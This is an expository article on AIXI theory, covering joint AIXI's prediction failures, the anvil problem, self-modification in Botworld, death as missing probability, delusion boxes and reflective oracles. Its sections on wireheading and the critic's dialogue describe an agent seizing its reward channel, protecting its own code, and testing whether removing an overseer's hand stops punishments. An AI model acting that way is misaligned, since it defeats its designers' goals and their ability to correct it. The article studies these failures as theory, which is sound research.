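The proof relies on programs that run forever but stop printing bits. It builds a string one bit at a time, using a threshold of 2^(−20) and an approximation of M from below. Whenever the approximation shows that one of the two possible one-bit extensions has a probability above the threshold, the procedure adds the other bit. Each addition excludes at least 2^(−20) of the available probability, so the procedure adds at most about a million bits. When it stops adding bits, neither extension has a probability above 2^(−20).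 The string itself is much more probable, because a short program can print it by following this procedure and then search forever without printing another bit. The program has to encode only the number 20, which gives it a weight of roughly 1/400 if we ignore constants. M therefore gives a probability of only about 1/1,300 to the sequence continuing at all.

Joining strings of this kind, with ever lower thresholds, produces an infinite sequence in which M repeatedly assigns probability close to 1 to there being no more bits. Writing every bit twice then gives the sequence in the theorem. Here M assigns the missing probability to the sequence ending rather than to a wrong rule, and its probability for the correct bit never falls below some positive constant.

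Wyeth and Hutter translate this into an environment where the agent presses 0 or 1 and receives the same bit as its reward. The odd-numbered bits are the actions and the even-numbered bits are the rewards. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct reward does not converge to 1.

Let J(e₁:ₜ ‖ a₁:ₜ) be the product of the probabilities that joint AIXI assigned to each percept as it arrived. In the echo environment the percepts equal the actions, and for the bad sequence

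$$J(a_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\to 0$$

The product tends to zero because infinitely many of its factors stay below a fixed number less than 1. If that number is 0.9, the product is below 0.00003 after a hundred such factors. AIXI's usual mixture ξ gives the echo rule a fixed weight w, and the echo rule predicts every percept with certainty, so ξ(a₁:ₜ ‖ a₁:ₜ) never falls below w. Therefore no constant c > 0 satisfies J ≥ c·ξ for every history, which means the joint mixture does not dominate the usual one. The convergence proof for universal prediction relies on dominance, so it does not apply to joint AIXI.

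The two mixtures differ because every hypothesis in M that includes the echo rule must also assign probabilities to the actions, and it loses weight when it predicts them badly. For example, a hypothesis that treats the actions as tosses of a fair coin loses half its weight with every action. On the bad sequence, such hypotheses lose so much weight that programs that print the history and then get stuck can have comparable weight.

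The result may also depend on which universal prior one uses. In a footnote to *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (October 2026), Bauwens and Kuznetsov write that they expect it to hold for some versions of M but not all. Wyeth and Hutter's prior agrees with the 2011 version only up to a constant factor, so the theorem does not automatically apply to theirs. Its proof can probably be adapted to common choices of weights, though.

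### What happens without the missing probability

M errs by assigning too much probability to the sequence ending, so one possible fix is to divide its probability for each possible next bit by the sum of those probabilities. Lattimore and colleagues prove that this normalised predictor learns the repeated bits in every such sequence. More generally, suppose a computable function f predicts infinitely many bits of a sequence, declines to predict the others, and is never wrong. Then the normalised predictor's probability for the correct bit converges to 1 at the positions f predicts. Normalising does not make prediction harder to compute, because M's predictions and the normalised ones are both limit computable.

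The proof deals with every program that prints a bit contradicting f. Cutting each program off at its first error turns it into one that prints a finite string and stops. Such programs have little weight in the long run, because they must contain information about where to stop. For example, a program that prints zeros forever keeps the same weight however many zeros have appeared, but a program that prints exactly n zeros has to contain the number n. The argument relies on a general version of this comparison, for which Lattimore and colleagues cite an unpublished proof by four other mathematicians.

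Wyeth and Hutter apply the theorem to agents. If the environment is deterministic and keeps returning percepts, the normalised version of joint AIXI eventually predicts those percepts correctly, even if an adversary who knows the prior chooses every action.

They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, a case Lattimore and colleagues had left open. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves a version of the result for a predictor that can consult a reflective oracle. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the known rule where it applies and copies the predictor's own probabilities everywhere else. With the oracle, this hybrid belongs to the predictor's hypothesis class, so the predictor can do worse than the hybrid by only a bounded amount. This argument can't be used for M, because M's predictions are not lower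 semicomputable and a hypothesis that copies them may lie outside its class.

### How quickly the errors shrink

The 2011 theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of the unpublished proof, but they obtain bounds by a different method. Let the error at a position be the normalised probability of the wrong bit. They prove that if a program of k bits can check the pattern, the squared errors over all the positions the pattern fixes sum to at most order k⁴·4^k. Because this sum is finite, the errors tend to zero. The positive result therefore no longer depends on the unpublished proof, at least for environments that respond to every possible sequence of actions.

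The plain sum of the errors can grow without limit even when the sum of their squares is finite. For example, the squares of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to about 1.64, but the numbers themselves have no finite sum. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that this can happen even if the label is always 0. For infinitely many lengths N, some sequence of N inputs produces a total error of at least the order of log N/(log log N)². This bound grows slowly, roughly doubling between N = 10^6 and N = 10^30.

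The bound on the squares falls to order k³(log k)⁴ when each label depends only on the latest input and a program can compute the label within a fixed time limit. For k = 10, ignoring constants, this is about 10^5, compared with 10^10 for a general pattern. The echo environment meets both conditions.

AIXI's usual mixture does better without normalisation. Its programs take the inputs as given, so for a rule of k bits its total error is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, however the inputs are produced. For a 1,000-bit rule, this bound is about 693 plus the constant. An agent that predicts its own actions therefore has a weaker guarantee, even for an environment that always returns 0.

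### Does joint AIXI choose the bad actions?

The negative theorem concerns a predictor facing actions constructed to defeat it, whereas joint AIXI chooses its own actions to maximise reward. In the echo environment, pressing 1 earns a reward of 1 and pressing 0 earns nothing. If joint AIXI eventually presses 1 at every step, its history is computable, unlike the uncomputable sequence used in the theorem. M then learns to predict that history, because it learns every computable sequence.

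This doesn't settle what happens in harder environments, where joint AIXI's behavior may itself be uncomputable. Wyeth says nobody knows whether the agent takes the unfortunate actions. If it did, the missing probability could affect its decisions as well as its forecasts. Suppose it has ten steps left in the echo environment and counts no reward after the sequence ends. M gives the sequence a 30% chance of continuing if the agent presses 1 and a 90% chance if it presses 0, with no chance of ending after that step. Pressing 1 throughout then has an expected reward of 0.3 × 10 = 3, while pressing 0 first and 1 afterwards has an expected reward of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The agent would therefore press 0 first and lose one reward, even though the sequence would not have ended if it had pressed 1.

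Normalising removes that danger, but the agent may still behave badly. The theorem covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, so its beliefs about actions it does not take may stay wrong, as AIXI's can.

Wyeth and Hutter avoid the loss of dominance with a different construction, which converts each hypothesis about the whole history into a hypothesis about percepts given actions before taking the weighted average. An action then no longer changes the weights, although a single hypothesis can still treat it as evidence. The resulting mixture dominates both joint AIXI's mixture and AIXI's. Joint AIXI's mixture therefore loses dominance because it reweights hypotheses by how well they predicted the actions, not because it includes hypotheses that link actions to percepts.

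The common claim that joint AIXI fails is therefore only partly established. Wyeth and Hutter have proved that prediction can fail in the worst case for the version without normalisation, but no one has given an example of an environment where joint AIXI's own choices cause this failure. Nor has anyone proved that it succeeds in every environment AIXI can learn. Wyeth calls the situation "messy" and concedes that the critics at MIRI had a point. He and Hutter think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to give AIXI a separate mixture over environments.

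## Can AIXI learn that it can be damaged, altered or switched off?

Hutter's separate mixture over environments preserves AIXI's theorems, but it leaves AIXI's own workings out of every hypothesis. Yudkowsky argued that such an agent would not understand threats to its own hardware. Rob Bensinger developed the argument in two LessWrong posts, the second titled *The Problem with AIXI*. He calls AIXI "Cartesian", meaning dualistic.

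### The anvil

Bensinger imagines a robot that runs AIXI using unlimited computing power. The robot gets rewards for scientific discoveries and may design its own experiments. It drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

To decide whether to drop the anvil, AIXI works out what percepts each program in its prior would output afterwards. One program may predict a black camera image, and another a loud noise and a reward of 1. AIXI also plans its later actions as though it will still be choosing in every future cycle. A program can predict that those actions will have no effect, but it cannot describe the process that chooses them as having stopped, because that process is outside the program. AIXI may therefore plan actions for after the anvil has smashed its head. Bensinger suggests it might expect to lift heavier objects without its clumsy body.

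He also claims that AIXI's prior has no hypotheses in which the percepts end. One commenter pointed out that this is wrong, since some programs compute forever without printing another percept.

Bensinger's other argument does not depend on that claim. A program that prints ordinary percepts until an anvil falls, and then stops, must contain instructions for stopping. If these take 20 bits, the program starts with about a millionth of the weight of the same program without them. AIXI's past observations fit both programs equally well, so they don't change this ratio. Bensinger compares AIXI to a person whose toaster keeps burning and cutting them in implausible ways one morning, but who still wouldn't conclude that making toast will end the universe.

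This argument is strongest against programs that only continue a pattern of pixels. After enough experience, AIXI's shortest accurate program might instead describe light, lenses and wires. Such a program would imply that a crushed camera sends no pictures, and would need extra bits to predict otherwise. Nobody has proved which kind of program would have more weight by the time AIXI encountered an anvil.

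### What AIXI can learn about its body

One of three AIXI researchers who commented anonymously on Bensinger's posts saw no real difference between receiving no more observations and receiving the observation "nothing" forever, with a fixed low reward. AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable version of the second case, so AIXI can learn that some actions lead to such a state and avoid those actions.

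AIXI's false belief that it will go on choosing actions is harmless in this case, because if every action after the anvil falls leads to a reward of 0, the best of them is still worth 0.

Suppose AIXI has 100 cycles left and expects a reward of 0.5 in each if it leaves the anvil alone. It assigns probability p to the anvil experiment destroying the robot, which would leave no further reward. If the robot survives, AIXI expects 0.6 per cycle. Its expected total reward is 60(1 − p) with the experiment and 50 without it, so it drops the anvil only if p is below 1/6.

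An inexperienced AIXI might badly underestimate p. The researcher replied that this is true of any learner, including a human, and has nothing to do with whether the learner knows its own algorithm. A commenter added that, without parental supervision, such mistakes would by now have maimed or killed the commenter's own children. The earlier pair of environments with reversed rewards showed that no agent can avoid every trap.

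The researcher proposed training AIXI as adults train children, by giving it very low rewards whenever it approaches something dangerous. This might be relatively easy because AIXI explores only when it expects to gain by it. The more exploratory variants of AIXI would be much harder to control.

*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue, considers a similar proposal. AIXI's defender says that after eight painful encounters with deadly things, AIXI would predict the ninth quite well. The critic replies that AIXI has learned to fear only small, passing punishments, and might still suspect there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff. It might also notice that a person's hand moves towards a button before each punishment, and test whether removing the hand stops the punishments.

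Other commenters thought AIXI could learn about its hardware by observation. One had discussed the problem with Hutter and reported Hutter's view that AIXI would form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as people see their own hand holding a pen. Another imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places, with shared data. Whenever one machine was destroyed, AIXI would find that it could no longer see or act there. It could then reasonably predict what would happen if it lost them all.

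### Damage to the calculation itself

These replies work better for cameras and motors than for the computer that chooses the actions. Bensinger considers giving AIXI a scanner that reports the states of its transistors as percepts. AIXI could learn how those readings correlate with everything else it sees, but it would still not expect damage to its memory cells to corrupt its memory, because its formula always uses the complete and correct history. Nate Soares, then a researcher at MIRI, wrote in a related discussion that AIXItl wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from interfering with the code that does its induction.

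The anonymous researcher had an answer to part of this. Suppose that after cycle 718 a fault makes the robot stretch out its right arm whenever AIXI chooses the left. An environment that includes this fault is still computable, so AIXI can learn about it. The same is true of any computable distortion of AIXI's percepts.

Another commenter extended the idea to complete replacement. In some hypotheses, AIXI's actions have no effect after a certain cycle, and a different program controls the robot. AIXI can therefore represent something very like being replaced. But the replacement must be computable, so it cannot be another exact AIXI. AIXI would also have to give the hypothesis substantial weight before seeing any replacement, because afterwards it would be too late to act on what it learned.

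A commenter who had argued at length that AIXI could learn the relevant facts about its body eventually identified the limit that the critics meant. Suppose one of AIXI's hypotheses simulates the robot and its computer in complete physical detail, and a laser cuts the simulated computer in half. In the next cycle, the simulation still sets the voltage on the computer's output wire to match whatever action AIXI is considering, so the severed computer keeps sending sensible commands.

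A longer program could disconnect the wire when the computer breaks, but AIXI would have to learn this rule separately, whereas it can work out what happens to a broken camera or motor from the physics alone. AIXI can therefore use what it knows about other machines to predict the result if the anvil crushes the whole robot, but its most natural model of the robot gives the wrong answer if the anvil crushes only the computer.

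### A game that requires rewriting oneself

Soares's *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* (2014) describes a game in which this boundary leads to a definite loss. The game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid of robots whose programs are part of the world. The robot Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and the robot Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. The game lasts five steps, and the player's score is the value of the cargo held by robots in the left cell at the end.

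Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's, but only if it is certain that Rob will keep its side of the bargain. It can't simulate Rob's enormous computer, so it inspects the first eight registers of Rob's memory. They must contain a short program that drops Rob's cargo and then does nothing for the rest of that step. To win, Rob has to do the following:

1. Move to the right cell.
2. Load the short program into its registers, where Omega can read it.
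3. Drop its own cargo while Omega does the same.
4. Pick up Omega's cargo.
5. Return to the left cell.

Soares lets Rob play the game repeatedly with its memory intact, so it has time to learn the rules. If Rob runs AIXItl, and AIXItl's output controls only the robot's external commands, Rob can never complete the second step, because AIXItl's actions don't affect the registers that Omega inspects. Rob will never get the $100, even by accident, however large AIXItl is and however long it trains. Full AIXI in an uncomputable version of Botworld would fail in the same way.

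The other way to connect AIXItl is to let its output rewrite Rob's program. AIXItl could then satisfy Omega, but after its first action the robot would run whatever program AIXItl had written, and the theorems about AIXItl would not apply to that program. One commenter expected AIXItl to replace itself with something useless almost immediately, because it starts with no knowledge of what its rewrites do. The scheme described earlier, which restores AIXItl from a backup after each program runs, would avoid this problem. The person who proposed it conceded that AIXItl would have no control over the backup and that a stricter Omega might object to it.

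A different commenter blamed the connection between AIXItl and the robot. The commenter argued that if an engineer built a robot that could not move right, no program could make it win, and its failure would not be evidence about the program's intelligence. The commenter added that people can't rewrite their own brains on request either. Soares replied that an ideal agent should have this ability even if humans lack it. Another commenter noted that Soares's winning program was written by someone who already knew the rules, so its success is not evidence that a learning agent could do the same.

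Soares also describes a game in which no one inspects code. Rob and Omega each get 2 if they cooperate. Rob can instead get 3 by exploiting Omega, but only after a long calculation that heats up Rob's computer. Omega can measure the heat and defects if it detects any, which leaves each of them with 1. Rob should avoid the calculation and take the 2. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs in every cycle and can't suspend them, so it always heats up and gets 1. A commenter suggested that if a robot were always hot, its temperature would reveal nothing, and Omega might then do better to cooperate. This wouldn't help against an Omega that simply defects whenever it detects heat.

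Soares's examples show that Hutter's optimality theorem for AIXItl does not apply to a machine whose code or heat affects the world. Soares objects to treating progress in AI as a matter of finding better approximations to AIXI, though he doesn't dismiss AIXI itself.

According to Everitt (2016), *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless if the agent anticipates the consequences of a rewrite and judges the resulting future by its current utility function. AIXI does not anticipate these consequences, because it assumes that it will choose by the same formula in every later cycle.

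### Death as missing probability

The programs that stop printing percepts allow a more formal treatment of death. An environment's probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than one, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies:

$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

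Here h is the history so far, a is the next action and e is a possible percept. If no percept arrives, the agent cannot act again, because its policy outputs an action only after a percept.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" considers environment models whose probabilities for the agent's next percept sum to less than 1, and interprets the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. It proves that, for an agent that maximizes the recursive value function, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent can therefore take death into account without an explicit concept of it. This disproves the broad claim that nothing in AIXI's hypothesis class can represent death.

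But the reward for death is fixed at 0, whatever other rewards the agent can get. Suppose an agent has three cycles left. Staying gives a reward of 0.9 in each cycle, for a total of 2.7, while jumping means certain death and is worth 0, so the agent stays. If we subtract 1 from every other reward, so that they range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, staying is worth −0.3 and jumping is still worth 0, so the agent jumps.

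Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally has no effect on an agent's choices, but it can change whether the agent avoids death or seeks it. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, the agent seeks certain death whenever an action offers it. They suggest that negative rewards might provide a safety mechanism, since the agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further, but they acknowledge that such an agent would also be dangerous.

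AIXI has to estimate its risk of death from experience, and survival biases the estimate. Suppose an environment kills the agent with probability 1/10 in each cycle, and a second hypothesis predicts the same percepts with no risk of death. If the two hypotheses start with equal weight, each cycle the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky one by 0.9. After 44 cycles, the probability of the risky hypothesis has fallen to about 1%. The true risk is still 1/10 per cycle, but the only evidence for it would be the agent's own death, and the agent can't learn from that.

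Martin and colleagues prove that if AIXI keeps surviving in a computable environment, its estimate of the risk of death from the actions it takes tends to zero, however dangerous those actions really are. This doesn't apply to actions it avoids, so AIXI can become sure that it will live forever while still believing that some actions would kill it. For example, if it never jumps off a cliff, it gets no evidence about jumping and may go on believing that the fall would be fatal.

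### Is the missing probability really a chance of death?

The theorems are sound, but they apply to physical destruction only if AIXI's missing probability corresponds to it. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does. A program may stop printing percepts because it is stuck in an irrelevant calculation rather than because it predicts that an anvil will crush the robot.

Under their alternative reading, the missing probability represents ignorance, and the Choquet integral pessimistically assigns it to the worst possible continuations. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, so the rule agrees with the recursive value function.

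The death and ignorance readings give different results when the lowest possible reward is not 0. Here is the choice between "Stay" and "Jump" again. Each missing cycle counts as 0 under the death reading and as the lowest possible reward under the ignorance reading.

| Range of rewards | Reading | Stay | Jump | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Death | 2.7 | 0 | Stay |
| 0 to 1 | Ignorance, worst case | 2.7 | 0 | Stay |
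| −1 to 0 | Death | −0.3 | 0 | Jump |
| −1 to 0 | Ignorance, worst case | −0.3 | −3 | Stay |

Under the ignorance reading, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so the agent chooses the same policy. Whether the agent prefers death therefore depends on both the reward scale and how the value function treats missing probability.

The ignorance reading doesn't always make an agent more cautious. In the earlier example of a safe action 1 and a risky action 2 with a higher reward, the death reading favors action 1, which is worth 1. But 1 is the lowest reward in this environment, so under the ignorance reading the agent assumes it will get at least 1 in every missing cycle. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

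Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and describe their analysis as exploratory. Under the death reading, the designer could instead give unfinished histories a very low utility. AIXI would then avoid histories it expects to end, but it would be no better at recognizing which physical events would end them.

### Agents that alter their own percepts

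An agent can also interfere with its own sensors. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studies this by adding a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment. One part of each action goes to the environment. The other part is a program for the box, which can replace the environment's next percept with any percept the agent chooses. At first the box passes every percept on unchanged.

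An agent that maximizes reward will program the box to report a reward of 1 forever, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P, because it gives a reward of 1 in every cycle if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), since the agent can never get more than 1. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will start using the box by the time P exceeds 2/3.

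Ring and Orseau consider three other agents. The first gets utility from observing that it has reached a goal, so it uses the box to show itself the right observations when this is quicker than reaching the goal. The second gets utility from correct predictions, so it makes the box produce something easy to predict. The third gets utility from observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It has little reason to use the box, because it learns nothing from percepts that it wrote itself.

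AIXI makes no mistake by using the delusion box, because doing so maximizes its reward. The designer wanted something else, so the failure is the designer's. The LessWrong entry *delusion box* notes that Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau point out that a Gödel machine would use the box too, so giving an agent a better ability to rewrite its own code would not solve the problem.

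They then make the agent's code part of the environment, which can read and change it. In their main example, the only program that can replace the agent's code is a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to 0. A reward-maximizing agent with a delusion box then gets a reward of 1 exactly as long as its original code survives, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. Unlike AIXI, this agent has hypotheses about which program it will run next, so it would have a strong reason to keep anvils away from its computer. But protecting its code may stop it from learning. If an environment deletes the code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, an agent that cares only about survival may never try that action again, even after the action has become safe.

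These results are less firmly established than those about missing probability. Ring and Orseau call most of them statements supported by arguments, and they show that the two agents are equivalent only under the special conditions of their example.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends giving an agent a utility function that depends on its model of the environment instead of its percepts. Such an agent has no reason to fool its own senses, because false percepts would not improve the world as its model describes it. The agent does need an accurate model. Without one, it has a more basic problem than self-deception, since it could harm itself by mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one.

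Wyeth and Hutter define a general version of AIXI whose utility function can rank histories in almost any way, but a history contains only actions and percepts. The function can therefore penalize a delusion only if the history shows that the agent created it.

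## Do reflective oracles make reasoning about oneself consistent?

AIXI's history records every action it takes, but none of its hypotheses can describe the calculation that chooses those actions. More computing power alone does not help, because a machine with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program but cannot, in general, predict another machine with one. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) avoid this problem with an oracle that answers questions about machines that use the same oracle, and sometimes answers at random.

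### An oracle that may toss a coin

The machines in this theory can toss coins and put questions to an oracle O. Each question names a machine M and a threshold p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may consult O too. Suppose for now that M always halts and outputs 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every question:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, O always answers 1.
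- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, O always answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

One way to try to break these rules is to write a machine L that asks the oracle whether L will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. L can ask about itself because programs can refer to their own code. An oracle that never randomizes has no correct answer. If it answers 1, L always outputs 0, and if it answers 0, L always outputs 1.

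Let x be the probability that O answers 1. Then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, L would output 1 more than half the time, and O would have to answer 1 every time, making x equal to 1. If x were above 1/2, O would have to answer 0 every time, making x equal to 0. Both are contradictions. But if x is 1/2, L outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and the rules allow O to answer with a fair coin toss.

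A diagonal argument reverses an answer to get a different one. But reversing a fair coin toss gives another fair coin toss, so L's behavior is consistent with the oracle's answers.

The oracle also stays consistent when a machine repeats a question. Suppose a machine asks the same question about itself three times and outputs 1 only if all three answers are 0. It outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)³, which equals 1/2 when x is about 0.206, so O can answer 1 with that probability. More generally, if a machine asks only this question, a limited number of times, its probability of outputting 1 is a polynomial f(x). If f(1) is at least p, O can always answer 1. If f(0) is at most p, O can always answer 0. Otherwise f(0) is above p and f(1) is below it, so f(x) equals p for some x between 0 and 1, and O can answer 1 with that probability.

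### Why a reflective oracle exists

A reflective oracle must answer all possible questions consistently at once, including those about machines that ask about one another. The existence proof uses an infinite list of probabilities, with one entry for each of the oracle's answers and one for each machine's output. It defines a way to update every entry in any such list. A machine's new probability comes from its next step of computation. If that step is a coin toss or a question to the oracle, the new probability is an average over the possible results. The oracle's new answer to a question is 1 if the machine's listed probability is above the question's threshold and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability.

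One list may therefore have many permitted updates. A reflective oracle corresponds to a list that is among its own permitted updates, which mathematicians call a fixed point. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists, provided that the permitted updates of each list form a set without gaps and do not change too abruptly from one list to the next. The permission to answer at random is what meets these conditions. Without it, the answer would jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and L shows that there might then be no fixed point. (In a comment on Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015), an earlier forum post, Wyeth noted that the argument needs one more technical property of the space of lists, and that the space has it.)

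### The connection with Nash equilibrium

John Nash used the finite version of Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Reflective oracles have a more direct connection to game theory, because an agent can use one to make decisions. Suppose the agent has two actions with expected utilities u(1) and u(0), both between 0 and 1. It constructs a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

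$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

E's probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks O whether it is above 1/2 and takes the corresponding action. Because the agent halts after one question, another agent's calculation can include it without an endless loop.

In matching pennies, let m be the probability that the Matcher shows heads and n the probability that the Mismatcher does. With 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the Matcher's machine outputs 1 with probability n, and the Mismatcher's with probability 1 − m. If n were above 1/2, the oracle would have to make the Matcher always show heads and the Mismatcher always show tails, so n would be 0, a contradiction. Assuming that n is below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent solution is for both players to toss fair coins. Each then knows the exact probability of the other's move but cannot use it to win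 more often.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the same holds for other games. When agents choose in this way, their probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective for the questions they ask. Conversely, one can build a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers to a finite set of questions. For ten questions about machines that each call the oracle at most three times, the game needs 70 players. Ten represent the answers, and the other 60 only ensure that repeated calls have the right probabilities.

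Classical game theory starts with a list of players, but here an opponent is part of the program that describes the world. This does not answer Yudkowsky's complaint about the prisoner's dilemma. The agents follow causal decision theory, so each treats its copy's move as fixed. With the earlier payoffs divided by 4, cooperating is worth 1/4 less than defecting whatever the copy does. E's probability is therefore 3/8, so the oracle's answer must make both agents defect.

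### Solomonoff induction and AIXI with an oracle

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) replaces the ordinary programs in Solomonoff's prior with machines that can consult a reflective oracle. Each machine reads the bits so far and outputs the next one.

Some of these machines can run forever, so the definition needs a rule for them. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but it may give either answer in between. If its answers switch from 1 to 0 at 0.4, a second machine can find this point by binary search, asking about 1/2, then 1/4, then 3/8, and so on. The answers 0, 1, 1, 0, … are the binary digits of 0.4. If the second machine tosses a fair coin after each answer and outputs the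 latest answer at the first heads, it outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6.

The second machine halts with probability 1, and each of its outputs is at least as likely as before. In effect, the oracle has arbitrarily divided the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. The hypotheses now give probabilities that sum to one, so there is no missing probability to interpret as death or ignorance.

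The reflective version of Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit by first drawing one of these repaired machines from the prior. It accepts the machine with the probability that the machine assigns to the data so far, and otherwise draws again. It then outputs the accepted machine's next bit. This procedure is itself a machine with access to the oracle, so the predictor belongs to its own hypothesis class.

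Reflective Solomonoff induction can even learn Putnam's adversary, an environment that consults the oracle to find out which bit the predictor considers less likely and always outputs that bit. The predictor's probability for each bit converges to 1/2. At that probability the oracle's answer is random, so the adversary's bits are random and 1/2 is the correct prediction. The earlier defence of Solomonoff's prior worked only if nothing in the environment depended on its predictions, a restriction that reflective Solomonoff induction does not need.

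Reflective AIXI makes the same change to AIXI, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. If it learns that it is in such a world, it plays an approximate Nash equilibrium. The oracle also settles ties between actions, at random if necessary, whereas an ordinary approximation of AIXI may never settle them.

The earlier proof showed that two deterministic AIXIs playing matching pennies forever cannot both give each other positive weight. Reflective agents can randomize, so the proof does not apply to them. But this solution changes the agent, and Hutter's original AIXI is still outside its own hypothesis class.

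### A class with a grain of truth

The fixed-point proof leaves open how hard it is to compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues construct one that is limit computable. They list all questions and build a table of answers in stages. At stage k, the table covers the first k questions, and each answer's probability is a multiple of 2^(−k). The procedure runs the machines for k steps and rejects any table that already breaks the rules. It then tries to extend a surviving table to the next stage, and backtracks if no extension survives. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the procedure backtracks to it only finitely often, and the answers converge.

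A limit computable oracle cannot give its users a method for solving the halting problem, but it can still answer questions about every machine because some of its answers carry little information. Suppose a machine runs a program and outputs 1 if the program halts. If the oracle answers 0 when asked about this machine, the program never halts. But the oracle may also answer 1 when the program never halts, so an answer of 1 does not show whether the program halts.

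The new hypothesis class consists of every environment that a machine can compute with the oracle's help, after the oracle has filled in any missing probability. It contains all computable environments and the Bayesian mixture of its own members. A machine with the oracle can also compute an optimal policy for that mixture, so a computable game played by several agents following such policies is in the class. Each agent therefore gives some weight to the environment it faces, which means the class has a grain of truth.

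This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility results, because they rely on assumptions that the class violates. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain that one of Nachbar's assumptions is that for each strategy that randomizes, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the random one gives a reasonable probability. But an agent with a reflective oracle can go through a list of all machines and, at step t, do the opposite of what the oracle reports about machine t. Every deterministic strategy is somewhere on the list, so each one eventually takes an action that this agent never would.

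Foster and Young's result is harder to avoid. They add a small random number to each payoff. A rational player chooses at random between two actions only if they look exactly equally good, which almost never happens after such a change. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. They also argue that the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value by how it fills in missing probability. The reply works mathematically, but it means the players are indifferent partly because of how the oracle treats machines that never halt, not only because of what they have observed.

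### Do the agents reach equilibrium?

A grain of truth lets an agent learn to predict what it observes, but it does not guarantee good play. The results depend on what the agents know at the start.

| What the players know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and one another's policies | Optimally | A Nash equilibrium, even after histories that never occur |
| A repeated game in which they see all past moves | Bayes-optimally | Their play eventually comes close to an approximate equilibrium |
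| Neither the game nor the other players | Bayes-optimally | No general guarantee |
| Neither the game nor the other players | Thompson sampling | The probability that each plays a near-best response tends to 1 |

The second result applies Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem. Leike and colleagues wrote that the result followed immediately from their construction, but Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, say that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove it, and they supply a proof. Players do not need to know their opponents' payoffs or that their opponents are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the next round come to choose heads or tails with roughly equal probability, without being told to randomize.

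If the players do not know the game, a dogmatic prior can prevent this. Leike and colleagues describe a Matcher that repeats heads, heads, tails forever and a Mismatcher that always shows heads, so the Matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. Under its prior, each player expects never to be rewarded again if it departs from its pattern, so neither does. Both learn to predict accurately what they will observe, yet the Matcher could win every round by always showing heads.

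Thompson sampling avoids this because its random draws keep the agents trying actions that a Bayesian agent might avoid forever. Leike and colleagues prove that the agents' play approaches equilibrium in every computable game, even if the agents start without knowing that other players exist. Their strategies are limit computable if the oracle is. The theorem does not specify how long convergence takes, and the agents may respond badly in situations that never arise. Like other asymptotically optimal agents, they may also fall into a trap while exploring.

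### A stricter definition

Leike and colleagues let the oracle answer at random for any threshold in the gap left by a stuck machine. In the example with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, it could toss a coin at every threshold between them. Wyeth and colleagues return to a stricter rule that requires a single switching point in that range. The oracle always answers 1 below the switching point and 0 above it, and may randomize only at that point.

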